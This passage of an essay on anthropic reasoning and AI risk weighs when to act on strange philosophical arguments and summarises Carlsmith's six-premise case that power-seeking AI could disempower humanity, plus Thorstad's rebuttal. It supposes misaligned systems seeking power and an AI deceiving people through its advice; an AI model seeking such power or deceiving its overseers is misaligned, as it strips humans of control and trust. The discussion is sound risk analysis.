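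This is the most useful of the three methods for anyone who knows what they value. If the value of outcomes is bounded, it can handle some infinite cases where SSA and SIA break down. But it moves much of the dispute into ethics, where people disagree just as much about totals and averages. The reference class problem returns too, because one must still decide whom to include in the average. If the people in the rooms also care about a large population outside, their price rises from 50p towards 67p. A causal decision theorist may refuse to count other people's choices, even when they are linked to their own. And the method doesn't help a cosmologist who wants to know which theory is true.

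### Would the decision change, and can it wait?

Before choosing among these methods, a decision maker can first check whether the choice would change her decision. A funder who would pay for a safety programme whenever the risk exceeds 1 per cent will pay whether the risk is 5, 14 or 98 per cent, so she doesn't need to know whether the doomsday argument is sound. Decision makers can set aside many of the arguments about AI for the same reason. The doomsday argument raises the probability of extinction but doesn't favour any particular way of preventing it. Evidential cooperation mostly changes priorities only modestly, and on Tomasik's own estimates, long-term work still comes out ahead of short-term work after accounting for the possibility that we live in a simulation.

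If the decision would change, the next question is whether it can wait. Suppose acting on an argument gains 100 units if the argument is sound and loses 20 if it isn't. At 10 per cent confidence, acting now has an expected value of −8, so waiting is better. At 30 per cent confidence, the expected value of acting now is 16. But if you could first find out whether the argument is sound, and acted only if it was, the expected value would be 30. Waiting is then better if the chance of getting the answer in time to use it is above about 53 per cent.

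Carlsmith favours waiting, in most cases, before acting on strange philosophical arguments. He wants philosophers to follow these arguments as far as they lead, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra compares to riding a "train to crazy town". But he would be cautious about letting their findings guide high-stakes decisions, especially where those findings conflict with common sense. A wiser civilisation could understand these questions better and do more about them, so helping humanity reach that stage looks good under many different answers.

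He also gives the main objection to waiting. If we live in a simulation, or if nearly all civilisations at our stage fail, there may be no wiser descendants to consult. Caution can also mean acting on a strange truth far too late. This is a fair warning, but the first two reasons for hurry come from the same kind of disputed argument we hoped to postpone. More ordinary deadlines are easier to defend. For example, it may be impossible to change a powerful AI system's goals once developers have set them.

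AI systems might do much of this reasoning themselves, which would shorten the wait. But developers can't use a system's advice to decide whether it was safe to build that system. The advice would also be hard to check. Mathematicians can verify a proof line by line, whoever or whatever wrote it, but there is no agreed test for whether SIA is correct. People would have to trust the system's judgement on a question where they could not easily catch a mistake or a deception. It therefore makes sense to delay choosing between SSA and SIA, but not to delay making AI systems trustworthy.

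### A risk estimate without anthropics

Carlsmith has written at length about anthropic reasoning, but he built his best-known argument about AI from other materials. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has six premises about what happens by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
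3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This grows until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and put the probability that all six were true at about 5 per cent. He raised that estimate to over 10 per cent in 2022. None of the premises depends on how many observers exist or on our place among them.

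Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doesn't rely on anthropic reasoning either. It disputes the inference that because power would help an AI system achieve its goals, the system would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Researchers can study AI systems to investigate whether they will have similar restraints.

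Adding the doomsday argument to an estimate like Carlsmith's would be difficult, because people who had lost power to AI might go on having children for a very long time. The argument is easier to apply to extinction. In the earlier example, the full doomsday shift raised a 10 per cent risk of extinction to 99.7 per cent. If the argument has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, the risk becomes 19 per cent, and if it has a 1 per cent chance, 11 per cent. Doubling the probability of any one premise in a six-step estimate would also roughly double the total, and for most of the premises, experiments and experience with AI can show whether that change is justified.
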